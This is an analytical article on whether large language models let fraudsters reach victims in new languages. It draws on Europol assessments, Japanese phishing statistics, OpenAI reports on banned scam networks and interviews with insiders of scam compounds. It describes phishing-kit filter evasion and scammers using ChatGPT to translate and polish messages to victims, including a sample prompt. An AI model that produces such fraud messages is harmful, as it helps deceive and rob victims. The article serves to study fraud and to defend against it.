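# How AI language models help fraudsters cross language barriers

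## Europol's warning and why language limited fraud

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that write, rewrite and translate text on request. They work in many languages, and users do not need to be able to read the result, so they are useful to anyone who writes to strangers abroad, including fraudsters. Much online fraud begins with phishing messages, which impersonate a bank, an employer or another trusted sender to obtain passwords, payment details or money. Other frauds require weeks of conversation. Many of those come from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, most often in Southeast Asia, where large numbers of workers defraud people online. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, wrote that organised crime in Asia kidnaps or indentures thousands of people for this work.

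The worry is that LLMs now let fraudsters deceive people whose language they do not speak. This combines three claims: that criminals use the tools, that the tools let them reach new victims, and that more people lose money as a result. A chatbot account on a seized laptop shows that the owner used the tool, but not how many victims the owner would have found without it.

### What Europol claimed, and when

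Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an early official warning, *ChatGPT* (2023), on 27 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. In workshops, experts from across the agency, from cybercrime to counterterrorism, found many criminal uses for ChatGPT, which then ran on a model called GPT-3.5. When they later checked the newer GPT-4, all of those uses still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced. This evidence is a demonstration by police specialists of what the software would produce, not crime data, so it cannot show how many fraudsters were doing the same thing.

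Europol wrote that clumsy spelling and grammar used to give basic phishing away, but that a fraudster could now impersonate an organisation or a person realistically "even with only a basic grasp of the English language". It did not say in public that the same held for every language, or that fraudsters would have a wider pool of victims. It listed translation among ChatGPT's general abilities but did not mention it in the passage on fraud. A longer version of the warning went only to law enforcement, so the experts may have gone further in private.

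Others made the bigger claim within days. Help Net Security's *Europol details ChatGPT's potential for criminal abuse* quotes the chief executive of a security vendor, not Europol, as saying that criminals using ChatGPT face "no language or culture barriers", though readers could easily attribute the line to the agency. About a week after Europol's report, Schneier and Raghavan predicted that a single scammer with a laptop would run hundreds or thousands of frauds at once, in every language.

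Two years later, Europol itself wrote in its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), or EU-SOCTA, that criminals can now produce messages "in multiple languages" and target victims precisely on a global scale. The EU-SOCTA is the agency's periodic survey of organised crime and draws on thousands of police investigations, a stronger basis than a workshop. But Europol gave no case or figure to support the sentence about languages, which describes what criminals can do rather than what they have been found doing. Europol also expected AI-driven translation, cloned voices and scripts from LLMs to keep improving romance fraud schemes.

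In *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its latest yearly assessment of internet crime (IOCTA), Europol credited generative AI with helping fraud networks outside the EU to personalise their stories and reach EU citizens at high speed. But it credited advertising on very large online platforms with overcoming "geographic or linguistic barriers". The two explanations are compatible, because someone still has to write the advert in a language the victim reads. Still, a fraudster can advertise abroad without using an LLM, so a rise in foreign victims would not by itself show that LLMs had caused it.

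### What a foreign language used to cost

The lure, the first message of a fraud, is the cheapest part because a fraudster needs it written only once and can then send a million copies. A well-funded gang would have little trouble hiring a competent translator for one email, though someone working alone may find it harder. Any mistake in the lure appears in every copy. Europol's remark about grammar concerned the cost of producing this first message.

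Each reply to a scam email makes more work for the fraudster, because people ask questions, get suspicious, go quiet and come back. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, observed that the opening email costs almost nothing per recipient, while each answer starts a labour-intensive exchange by email and sometimes by phone. The extreme case is romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, in which the fraudster builds affection or friendship before steering the victim into a fake investment. This takes weeks or months, and someone has to write in the victim's language throughout.

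Fraudsters also need local knowledge, such as which office sends which letter, what a bank calls its own products, and how formally a clerk addresses a customer. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) gives the example of Switzerland. Recipients in the French-speaking part dismissed emails in Standard German out of hand. In the German-speaking part, even correct Standard German could raise suspicion if the sender claimed to be Swiss but used none of the usual Swiss turns of phrase. In the paper's judgement, which is not based on a test, generative models remove this protection, especially if they are further trained on Swiss media and company documents.

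### What LLMs add to older machine translation

Years before ChatGPT's release in 2022, a fraudster could paste a scam message into Google Translate and get a free, mostly intelligible translation in a language he could not read. So LLMs can only have removed the part of the language barrier that remained after those tools.

Older translation tools did not account for the purpose of a text. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) describes conventional systems as treating translation as a fixed mapping from a source text to a target text. The user has nowhere to enter who is speaking to whom, or in what mood. An LLM accepts these details as instructions, can take the earlier conversation into account, and will rewrite the result if the user asks for something warmer or shorter. In one of the paper's examples, a model given no instructions translated "I am glad that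 you agree" into stiff French with the formal *vous*. When the instructions described a sarcastic chat between two female friends, it used the casual *tu* and a lighter phrasing.

Merx and colleagues measured the effect by having the same model translate out of English with and without such instructions, in more than 50 languages. Another LLM scored how well each translation suited its stated audience and purpose, from 0 to 100, and they checked its ratings against those of native speakers in five languages. Instructions raised the score of a mid-sized model by 16.9 points on average. Arabic and Japanese, which build social rank into their grammar, gained 20 to 28 points, while French, Italian and Dutch gained 13 to 16. Gujarati and Zulu, which have far less training text, gained little. On a smaller set of languages, conversation improved by 16.5 points and how-to texts by only 2.5. If these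 patterns hold for fraud, an LLM's ability to adapt its language helps far more in a chat with a victim than in a formal notice from a fake bank, and speakers of languages with little training text keep some of their old protection.

Direct comparisons also favour LLMs. In the 2025 round of WMT, the main annual contest for translation systems, Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task, according to Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*. For dialogue there is a closer test. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, ran ten systems on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, and had an LLM judge check each translation for meaning, for intent and tone, and for social fit. Most of the LLMs beat the dedicated translation systems. Every system, LLMs included, did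 best on meaning and worst on social fit. Over conversations of six turns, three LLM setups met 92 to 94% of the criteria, while NLLB, a dedicated translation model, met 45%. (Google Translate took part only in the single-sentence test.)

Part of that large gap arises because the LLMs received a description of the scene and notes on both cultures, while the dedicated systems received only the text. Haznitrama and Oh acknowledge that they ran no test with equal information, but they found that on difficult scenes the LLMs fell from 51.3% to 36.4% when they had to translate without any context. Tiny Aya, a small LLM, did about as badly as NLLB over six turns, even with context. The advantage therefore requires both a capable model and a user who explains the situation, which a fraudster in the middle of a conversation knows well enough to do.

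### When a new language pays

A little arithmetic shows which of these costs matters when. The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A fraudster's profit from one campaign in one language is

Profit = N·r·(q·v − c) − F

where N is the number of messages he sends, r the share of recipients who reply, q the share of repliers who end up paying, v the average payment, c the cost of handling one reply, and F the fixed cost of working in that language at all: translating the lure, learning the local customs, finding someone who can read the answers.

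Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages and one recipient in a thousand replies (r = 0.001). Of those 1,000 repliers, 2% pay (q = 0.02), at $500 each, and each reply costs him $4 to handle. He collects $10,000 from twenty people and spends $4,000 on handling, which leaves $6,000 before F, the cost of the language. If F is $10,000, he loses $4,000 and will leave these people alone. If software brings F down to $500, he earns $5,500. The recipients reply and pay at the same rates in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the lower language cost.

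Speakers of small languages had more of this protection, because F is almost as high for a language with few speakers as for one with many. With a tenth as many people to write to, the campaign earns $600 before subtracting F, so it loses $9,400 if F is $10,000 and makes only $100 if F is $500.

This is the simplest argument that LLMs let fraudsters reach new victims. It assumes that older machine translation had not already achieved most of the reduction in F. For a fraudster who was content with Google Translate's output, F may have been close to $500 for years, so an LLM would have to help by changing r, q or c.

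### Herley's filter

A decade before ChatGPT, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a reason to doubt that a better-written lure always helps. He asked why the senders of advance-fee emails, the ones about stolen millions, so often claim to be in Nigeria, a country many people associate with scams. They already invent details such as a dead general and a secret deposit box, so they could surely invent a different location. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country.

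Herley argues that the absurdity helps the fraudster find gullible people. Sending emails takes almost no effort, but corresponding with people who reply takes much more, so the fraudster wants to avoid long exchanges with people who back out at the end. He cannot tell in advance who is gullible, but if his email is implausible enough, almost everybody will delete it, and the few who answer are more likely to be. Herley thought a more sober email would almost certainly bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but would still lower the profit.

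The invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose F stays at $500 and fluent, believable text raises the reply rate tenfold, to r = 0.01, but the additional people who reply are warier, so q falls to 0.005. Then 10,000 people reply and 50 of them pay.

| Invented case (F = $500) | Replies | Payers | Income | Handling | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible lure, c = $4 | 1,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $5,500 |
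| Fluent lure, c = $4 | 10,000 | 50 | $25,000 | $40,000 | −$15,500 |
| Implausible lure, c = $0.50 | 1,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $500 | $9,000 |
| Fluent lure, c = $0.50 | 10,000 | 50 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $19,500 |

When each reply costs $4 to handle, the fluent lure finds more than twice as many victims as the implausible one but loses money. At 50 cents it is the most profitable option in the table. The two lures are equally profitable at a handling cost of about $1.67. Herley's rule gives the same result: pursuing everyone in a group is profitable only if the share who will yield money exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of a failed attempt and G the net gain from a successful one. With C at $4 and G at $496, that threshold is 0.8% of repliers, which is below the implausible lure's 2% but above the fluent lure's 0.5%. If C falls to 50 cents, the threshold drops to 0.1% and the fluent lure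 exceeds it, so fluency is most profitable when conversation also becomes cheap.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Herley's argument. First, he compared a model with a catalogue of emails but had no testimony from fraudsters, and a lure can filter well even if nobody designed it to. Second, his argument is about the scammers' story, not their grammar. He in fact credited them with mastering a language that is not native to most Nigerians. A fraudster could have an LLM put the same preposterous story into flawless Korean, which would keep the filter and reduce only F.

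In 2023 Schneier and Raghavan built directly on Herley's work. They argued that fraud was limited by the labour of talking people into paying, not by the number who answer the first email, and that LLMs were about to take over that labour. In the example's terms, they predicted that c would collapse, making the filter unnecessary. By 2026 Europol was describing something close to this, with fraud centres increasingly using voice chatbots to screen victims in bulk before a human operator takes over. The lure no longer has to sort victims there because the automated first conversation does it.

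The timing of text scams is also loosely consistent with the prediction. According to *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile scam messages from Reddit, scams that depend on a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as consumer LLMs became widely available. But phishing kits, ready-made software for running fake websites that collect victims' details, were spreading in the same period and also made small campaigns easier to launch. We therefore cannot tell from the dates alone whether LLMs, phishing kits or both caused the rise.

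## Bulk phishing in the victim's language

In bulk phishing, usually nobody talks to the victim. The victim follows a link in a message to a copy of a real login page and types in a password. In terms of the invented example, the website handles each reply for almost nothing, so c is close to zero. The fraudster therefore has no reason to put off wary people with an implausible story, and he wants the most believable text he can get. If LLMs have opened a new country to foreign fraudsters, the effect should appear in bulk phishing. Japan is a good place to look because a security company has claimed that this happened there, and the authorities publish detailed figures.

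### From the lure to the stolen account

Many of the emails aimed at Japan in early 2025 led to sites built with a phishing kit called CoGUI. Proofpoint, an American email security company, reports in *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* that criminals have used the kit since at least October 2024. It recorded about 50 campaigns a month, most of which lasted three to five days. The largest included tens of millions of messages. Proofpoint counted 172 million messages in January 2025, and news outlets reported a total of 580 million for January to April.

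Most of the lures impersonate Amazon. Others impersonate the payment service PayPay, the online retailer Rakuten, Apple, banks, transport cards or the national tax agency. They ask the recipient to update an account, or offer gift points. The wording hardly varies. *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (Kato 加藤, 2026), a set of slides by the head of the steering committee of Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing, shows mass mailings in which only the brand changes. A fraudster can therefore use one good Japanese text for millions of messages, and could copy much of it from Amazon's genuine customer notices.

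Phishers then need machines to send the message from and ways to get it past spam filters. Hiratsuka (平塚, 2025), in *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向*, reproduces emails that look like polite sentences to the recipient but have junk characters in invisible, zero-size type between the words, which turn the raw text that a filter checks into gibberish. From February 2025, phishers also routed links through Google Translate's web addresses to make them look harmless. For some brands, such links made up nearly half of a month's reports.

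When someone clicks, CoGUI checks the visitor's location, browser language and device. It shows the fake page only to visitors who fit the target profile and sends the rest to the genuine site, which helps hide the fake page from automated security scanners. In the Amazon campaigns, the fake page asks for a username and password, then for card details.

Finally, the thief has to turn the stolen details into money. In 2025 some thieves did this through online brokerage accounts. Brokers had tightened identity checks on withdrawals, Kato explains, so the thieves manipulated stock prices instead. They first bought a cheap, thinly traded stock for themselves. Then they logged in to victims' accounts, sold the holdings there and spent the proceeds on the same stock, which drove up its price. Finally, they sold their own shares. Proofpoint saw more finance-themed CoGUI campaigns in April 2025,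 when these hijackings peaked, and found a copy of the kit labelled in Chinese for Rakuten's brokerage. But Proofpoint could not confirm with high confidence that CoGUI had supplied the stolen passwords.

Better Japanese improves the wording of the lure and the fake page, but the fraudsters still have to supply the sending machines, a way to evade filters and the plan for manipulating a share price.

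### Proofpoint's argument about Japan

In May 2025 Proofpoint recorded 770 million scam emails worldwide, its highest monthly total. It analysed the 240 million that contained sender data and found that 81.4% of them, about 195 million, targeted Japanese speakers, according to *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May*, a Kyodo news agency report published in The Star. The other 530 million may have had different targets, so the headline's "over 80 per cent" applies to fewer than a third of the emails.

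Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan attributed the change to generative AI. She said unnatural wording used to give fraud away, but generative AI writes natural sentences. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, her colleague Ryan Kalember said phishing in Japanese had been rare for many years because hackers could not speak the language or match the culture. He said ChatGPT now supplies both the language and the cultural knowledge. In his example, a fraudster asks how a Japanese supplier to a school district would write to a stranger about changing its billing details.

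An LLM would be a real help with that letter, because the fraudster would have no original to copy and the right degree of formality matters a great deal. But the letter is a targeted business fraud, while the CoGUI messages are mostly account notices, the kind of text for which copying or older machine translation already came closest to being good enough. The argument that LLMs serve as a writing tool comes from Proofpoint executives' remarks to the press, and the company's technical account of the kit does not mention it.

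### What the Japanese records show

The dates fit the argument poorly. Proofpoint told Kyodo that scam email began to rise sharply around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. Monthly volume then stayed between 100 and 200 million emails until the end of 2024 and passed 500 million in 2025, more than two years after the release. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, or may have waited for better ones, but CoGUI's appearance in late 2024 is much closer to the 2025 jump. Mass phishing in Japanese was not new either, since Proofpoint had published a report on it in 2020.

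Kato's slides contain a longer series based on the phishing messages that people in Japan reported to the council. They also show national losses from fraudulent bank transfers and card fraud.

| Year | Phishing reports | Change on year | Bank transfer fraud (billion yen) | Card fraud (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 224,676 | | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| 2021 | 526,504 | +134% | 0.8 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | 968,832 | +84% | 1.5 | 43.7 |
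| 2023 | 1,196,390 | +23% | 8.7 | 54.1 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | +44% | 8.7 | 55.5 |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | +43% | 10.4 | 51.1 |

Phishing reports more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, and grew most slowly in ChatGPT's first full year. Hiratsuka, whose organisation receives these reports, traces the mass mailings back to about 2018. She lists causes unrelated to writing: the pandemic moved fraud and shopping online, Japan's spam filtering was weaker than in Europe and America, and few Japanese companies had adopted the technical checks that expose a forged sender.

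The column for fraudulent bank transfers does fit the LLM explanation, since losses rose almost sixfold in 2023. But Kato points to another cause, real-time phishing, in which the thief uses the bank's real site while the victim is still typing into the fake one, and so can use a one-time password before it expires. The yearly totals don't distinguish losses due to LLMs from losses due to real-time phishing.

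The senders are probably foreigners. Proofpoint judges that several groups of Chinese-speaking criminals use CoGUI, and Sota noted that the number of emails fell sharply around the Lunar New Year of 2025. People who write in Chinese and steal from Japanese speakers need translation, and an LLM is an obvious source. The holiday dip is good evidence about who runs the campaigns, but it doesn't show how they translate.

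Phishing reports fell sharply in February 2026. Kato attributes the drop to the disabling of botnets (networks of infected computers) and of malicious proxies that send traffic through ordinary household connections. About 69.7% of the phishing email had been coming from China, apparently through such machines, and that share fell to 5.2%. LLMs were just as available in February as in January. The mid-month Lunar New Year may explain part of the drop, but sending capacity still seems to have limited the volume far more than the ability to write Japanese.

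Trend Micro, another security vendor, notes in *多要素認証の必須化後も減っていない「証券口座乗っ取り」の現状* that similar brokerage hijackings had occurred in recent years in Europe, America and other Asian countries, including China, Taiwan and South Korea, while the many cases in Japan came in 2025. This supports Proofpoint's view, since one would expect this order if a language barrier had protected Japan until recently. But the same order would also result if criminals had only recently noticed how many Japanese brokers let customers trade with just a password.

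Police have found one foreign group using AI to translate into Japanese, for a technical-support scam rather than bulk email. Such scams frighten computer users with fake warning screens. In May 2025 Indian investigators, working with Japan, arrested six people over the scam, which targeted Japanese victims. Japan's National Police Agency (警察庁) states in *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026) that the group used generative AI to choose targets, create the warnings and translate into Japanese. It is not known whether the group could have managed with older translation software.

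### Messages and money

Message counts are a poor guide to how many people lose money, and the brokerage frauds show how far apart the two can drift. In April 2025 the council received 62,878 reports of phishing that impersonated brokers, and in July it received 55,023, only an eighth fewer. Over the same period fraudulent trades fell from 3,027 to 929, according to the Financial Services Agency (金融庁), in *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026). The combined value of shares sold and bought in hijacked accounts fell from about 305 billion yen to 48 billion. (These sums count both the sale and the purchase, so they are much larger than what customers lost.)

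Between those two months, many brokers had introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. By early July, 79 of them had decided to make it compulsory. The phishers adapted by sending fake requests to set up multi-factor authentication. Fraudulent trading never returned to its April level, though there is no reason to think that the phishers' Japanese had got worse. In June 2026 the agency recorded 102 fraudulent trades worth about 1.1 billion yen.

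Bank fraud losses reached a record in 2025, but companies accounted for the increase. The police counted 4,747 fraudulent transfers worth about 10.4 billion yen (roughly $65 million) and attribute about nine in ten to phishing. China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026) reports that companies' losses more than quadrupled to about 4.7 billion yen, while the total rose by only 1.7 billion. Individuals, the main targets of fake Amazon notices, must therefore have lost at least 1.8 billion yen less than the year before.

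Much of the damage to companies began with a telephone call. Kato describes a caller who poses as the bank, obtains an employee's email address, sends a phishing message and talks the employee through the fake site. The caller, whether a person or voice software, has to speak convincing Japanese. Card fraud fell slightly in a year when phishing reports rose by 43%.

### Other languages

Outside Japan the evidence is thinner. According to Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2025* (2025), which covers March 2024 to February 2025, most of the email fraud that researchers track is in English. This is consistent with the Japanese figures, because this fraud mostly depends on a reply or a payment, as with advance fees and false invoices, whereas CoGUI collects passwords. Proofpoint states in the introduction that attackers are "no longer hindered by languages or locations, thanks to generative AI",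 but later predicts only that criminals "will likely be able to expand their target pool".

Proofpoint's one detailed example is a scammer it calls TA2900, who emails people in France, and occasionally Canada, several times a week. The scammer claims that the landlord's bank details have changed and asks people to send their next rent payment to a new account. Proofpoint thinks AI may have helped write the emails because some of the phrasing is unusual, but it cannot confirm this. In Japan, by contrast, the company treated natural phrasing as a sign of AI. If both natural and unusual phrasing count as evidence, we cannot learn much from the phrasing about who or what wrote an email.

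A Proofpoint vice-president extended the argument to Arabic in an opinion piece for Khaleej Times (2025). He described a growing wave of non-English fraud and reported that email fraud attempts had risen by 29% in the United Arab Emirates while falling globally. He suggested AI as one possible reason. ITPro had described a similar pattern, citing a 2024 industry report in which attempts at business email fraud rose in countries where English is not an official language. We would expect such increases if language barriers no longer protected people, but the figures cover attempts rather than successful frauds, and fraudsters might have turned to those countries for other reasons.

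### Controlled tests of LLM-written phishing

Experiments can control for factors that vary in crime statistics. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write eight phishing emails for each of them. They gave the model four levels of personal information, ranging from only the recipient's workplace to the workplace plus the person's name, job, duties, a coworker's name and a project the two shared. Participants knew that the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

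Each added level raised the score by 2.4 points and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Details that matched a participant's routine helped, while wrong or vague details, or a request through an unlikely channel, made participants suspicious. The same model wrote every email, so the differences came mainly from the information it was given about the recipient. This supports the idea that local knowledge is a separate obstacle from grammar. A CoGUI message relies on little more than the likelihood that the recipient shops at Amazon, so it is closer to the bottom of that scale.

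These are stated intentions rather than clicks. Francia and colleagues cite a field experiment by Czybik and others that measured clicks after sending LLM-written emails based on web searches to about 7,700 people. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, gives click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns, both taken from an industry report. The gap does not measure the value of fluency, because campaigns can also differ in their targets and in how much the senders know about them.

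Francia and colleagues did not compare languages, and none of their emails came from someone who could not read the language it was written in. Chen and colleagues sort their 56 studies by focus and type of message but not by language. To test the claim about Japan, researchers could give the same lure to senders who know no Japanese, have some use an LLM and others an older translation tool, and compare the click rates for their messages with the rate for a native writer's version.

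## Conversations with victims through translation

A phisher can reuse one translated notice, but a fraudster who talks to his victims needs a translation of every message he sends or receives. OpenAI can see what users type into its chatbot, ChatGPT, and since 2025 it has published several cases of scammers using it to translate whole conversations with victims.

### The loop in "Wrong Number"

In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a network of ChatGPT accounts, probably in Cambodia, that ran a task scam. This is a fake job offering high pay for trivial online tasks, in which workers must pay money in to collect their earnings. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and other languages, mainly English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Typically, ChatGPT translated an incoming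 message into Chinese, then translated the operator's Chinese reply into the language of the original message.

Suppose a recruit in Rwanda asks in Kinyarwanda when she will be paid. The operator pastes her question into ChatGPT, reads it in Chinese, types an excuse in Chinese and sends her the Kinyarwanda translation, which he cannot judge himself. Translating it back into Chinese might reveal a changed meaning, but it would be a poor check on whether the excuse sounded polite or odd.

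OpenAI divides the fraud into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the cold contact. The network used ChatGPT to write job adverts and texted one to what looked like random British mobile numbers. One of the numbers belonged to an OpenAI investigator, hence the name "Wrong Number". People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The introductory messages on those apps were stock texts that would suit any conversation, and they do not seem to have come from OpenAI's models.

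In the zing, the stage where scammers build enthusiasm, the operators translated their chats with the "employees", which mixed instructions with talk of earnings and bonuses. OpenAI's fuller account of the case, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), adds that some recruits received a small payment early on to win their trust. At least once, an operator had ChatGPT invent a conversation among several people about how much they had earned.

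The scammers eventually demanded money from the recruit. This could be a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or a purchase of cryptocurrency that the recruit had to send to a "merchant" and would supposedly get back. In one Telegram message, the scammers asked for just £20 worth of cryptocurrency.

Cold messages were a minority of what the network generated with ChatGPT. It used the tool mostly for sentences that nobody could prepare in advance. Producing these used to be the expensive part of working in a foreign language.

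This network worked in Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole alongside English and Spanish, so adding a language with fewer speakers had evidently become easy enough to be worth trying. ChatGPT may be only part of the reason, because Google Translate already covered all six languages before ChatGPT's release. Merx and colleagues also found that giving an LLM instructions helped only a little in the languages they tested that have little training text, so the Kinyarwanda messages may have been much clumsier than the Spanish ones.

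### Other networks that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *Task scam* (February 2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated short comments between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at, for example, $300 a day, and a "mentor" then taught the target to post five-star reviews on fake websites of luxury brands. The mentors accounted for more of the activity than the recruiters. OpenAI does not say whether the victims spoke Urdu or English.

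The other case, in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), was a scam network whose operators mainly used Chinese. They posed as young women and commented, often about golf, on the social media posts of men over 40, many of them doctors. More frequently, they translated what looked like private chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they gave ChatGPT a fake woman's job, education and hobbies and asked for a flirtatious reply.

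OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) covers a larger mix of frauds run from in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city near the Thai border. The same network ran romance and investment schemes, offered fake gambling bonuses, and posed as police officers collecting fines. It used ChatGPT to generate and translate messages to targets, translate messages between staff, and keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines.

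| OpenAI case | Languages | Fraud | Signs that victims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong Number", June 2025 | Chinese to and from English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German, Haitian Creole | Task scam | Recruits demanded refunds; reports outside ChatGPT |
| Fake reviews, February 2025 | Urdu and English | Task scam | Some conversations and online reports |
| Golf and romance, February 2025 | Chinese to and from Japanese and English | Romance-baiting | Chats mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars |
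| Poipet, July 2026 | Victims' languages not named | Investment, romance, gambling, police impersonation | Chats mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars; possibly hundreds of targets |

OpenAI could not verify any of the losses. It sees the text that scammers paste into ChatGPT but not the bank transfer that may follow, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. The refund demands in "Wrong Number" are probably the best evidence of the four, because people rarely demand refunds for money they never paid.

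Many of the conversations failed. In the romance-baiting case, some targets called the scheme a scam or told the operator to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. In the Urdu-English case, targets were highly sceptical, and mentors had to ask why people had stopped writing. OpenAI concluded that few of them probably paid. A target who correctly names the scam has understood the messages, so the translation worked even though the fraud failed. Targets can also use the same software. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them.

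According to that October 2025 overview, scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation, and most of the operations added it to frauds they already knew how to run. In one variation, scammers translated a whole conversation from Chinese at once rather than message by message. Targets who joined a WhatsApp investment group saw half a dozen members chatting about their trades, all of them played by the scammers.

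Translation was also the most common use of AI in a scam that OpenAI named "False Witness", in which fake lawyers offered to recover fraud victims' lost money. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the scammers asked the model for replies in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. The same report describes "Date Bait", a fake dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. ChatGPT translated between its Indonesian-speaking workers and their Chinese-speaking supervisors, so translation can also affect whom a compound recruits. Targeted advertising seems to have brought in much of the business, and OpenAI judged that how a scam reaches people matters a good deal to its success, however much AI the scammers use.

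All these cases come from one company's records of accounts it caught. They show that scammers use LLMs to translate conversations, but not how common this is or how the same scammers would have fared with an older tool.

### What insiders told researchers

Some evidence of how common this is comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they asked reported daily use of ChatGPT.

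The workers copied and pasted text. Thirty of the 34 described using a VPN, which hides a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports that other compounds use chat software with built-in translation.

Gressel and colleagues classed three uses as routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 described them:

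- Polishing: the operator pastes in a rough draft, or the output of a translation tool, and asks for a particular style, such as that of an "upper-class professional".
- Translation: operators write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.
- Drafting replies: the operator pastes in the victim's latest messages or the whole chat, and ChatGPT proposes an answer that fits.

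Some operators still used older machine translation for the meaning and then an LLM to polish the tone, which is roughly what one would expect from tests of translation quality. A few compounds also handed out collections of successful prompts, such as "Translate into Spanish using a warm affectionate tone".

Gressel and colleagues describe the translations as native-level. The interviews cannot really establish this, because an operator who needs ChatGPT to write Arabic cannot judge the result. The figure of 34 out of 34 comes from people the researchers found through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, not from a random sample of scam workers. Still, such unanimity is hard to explain unless ChatGPT was very widespread in the compounds the interviewees knew.

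### Polishing English for American victims

*ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, includes a detailed account of the first of those uses from Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan. He says a recruiter promised him a customer service job in Bangkok, but captors took him to KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar, and held him for four months. He targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their adverts on property websites. He posed as a rich investor, sometimes a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer, and steered them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. His bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money, and they beat workers who missed their targets.

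Okindo and many of his fellow workers used the free version of ChatGPT to sound American, down to local expressions. "You need to feel familiar," he told Reuters. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in an American town, he pasted the question into the chatbot and sent back a plausible answer.

Okindo describes using ChatGPT to improve messages in English, with no translation involved. A rancher who writes correct English but knows nothing about the local property market would make an estate agent suspicious. ChatGPT supplied that local knowledge, which an older translation tool could not have done. Testimony like his therefore supports the claim that LLMs make scammers more convincing, but it doesn't show whether LLMs help them reach victims they previously couldn't communicate with.

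Reuters could not verify his full story, but a Kenyan anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among those freed, and the outline of his account matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told Reuters. One of two Burmese men who also spoke to Reuters said that he used ChatGPT to write poems and flirtatious messages, which let him court dozens of targets at once.

### Why people still do the typing

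If ChatGPT can translate a victim's message and draft the reply, the human operator who passes messages between them may not be needed. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust, almost entirely through text. The other 13% included managers, technical staff and the senior specialists who take over to extract money.

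Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than using an LLM through its API, which lets one program use another. This is plausible because the compounds hold many of these workers by force and keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for necessities. A worker with a free ChatGPT account also adds almost nothing to the software bill, whereas a gang would pay for every message an automated system read or wrote. The insiders' comparison did not include prices, so it is unclear how much cheaper an API would have to become before a gang switched.

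Gressel and colleagues had heard of gangs automating the first contact with victims, but not the whole trust-building stage. They expect gangs to automate that stage too as prices fall, while skilled people keep handling the final step of getting the money. The "Date Bait" scam had already automated part of the trust-building by early 2026. Its adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators and automated chat then continued the conversation on Telegram before a "mentor" asked for money.

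### A week with an artificial friend

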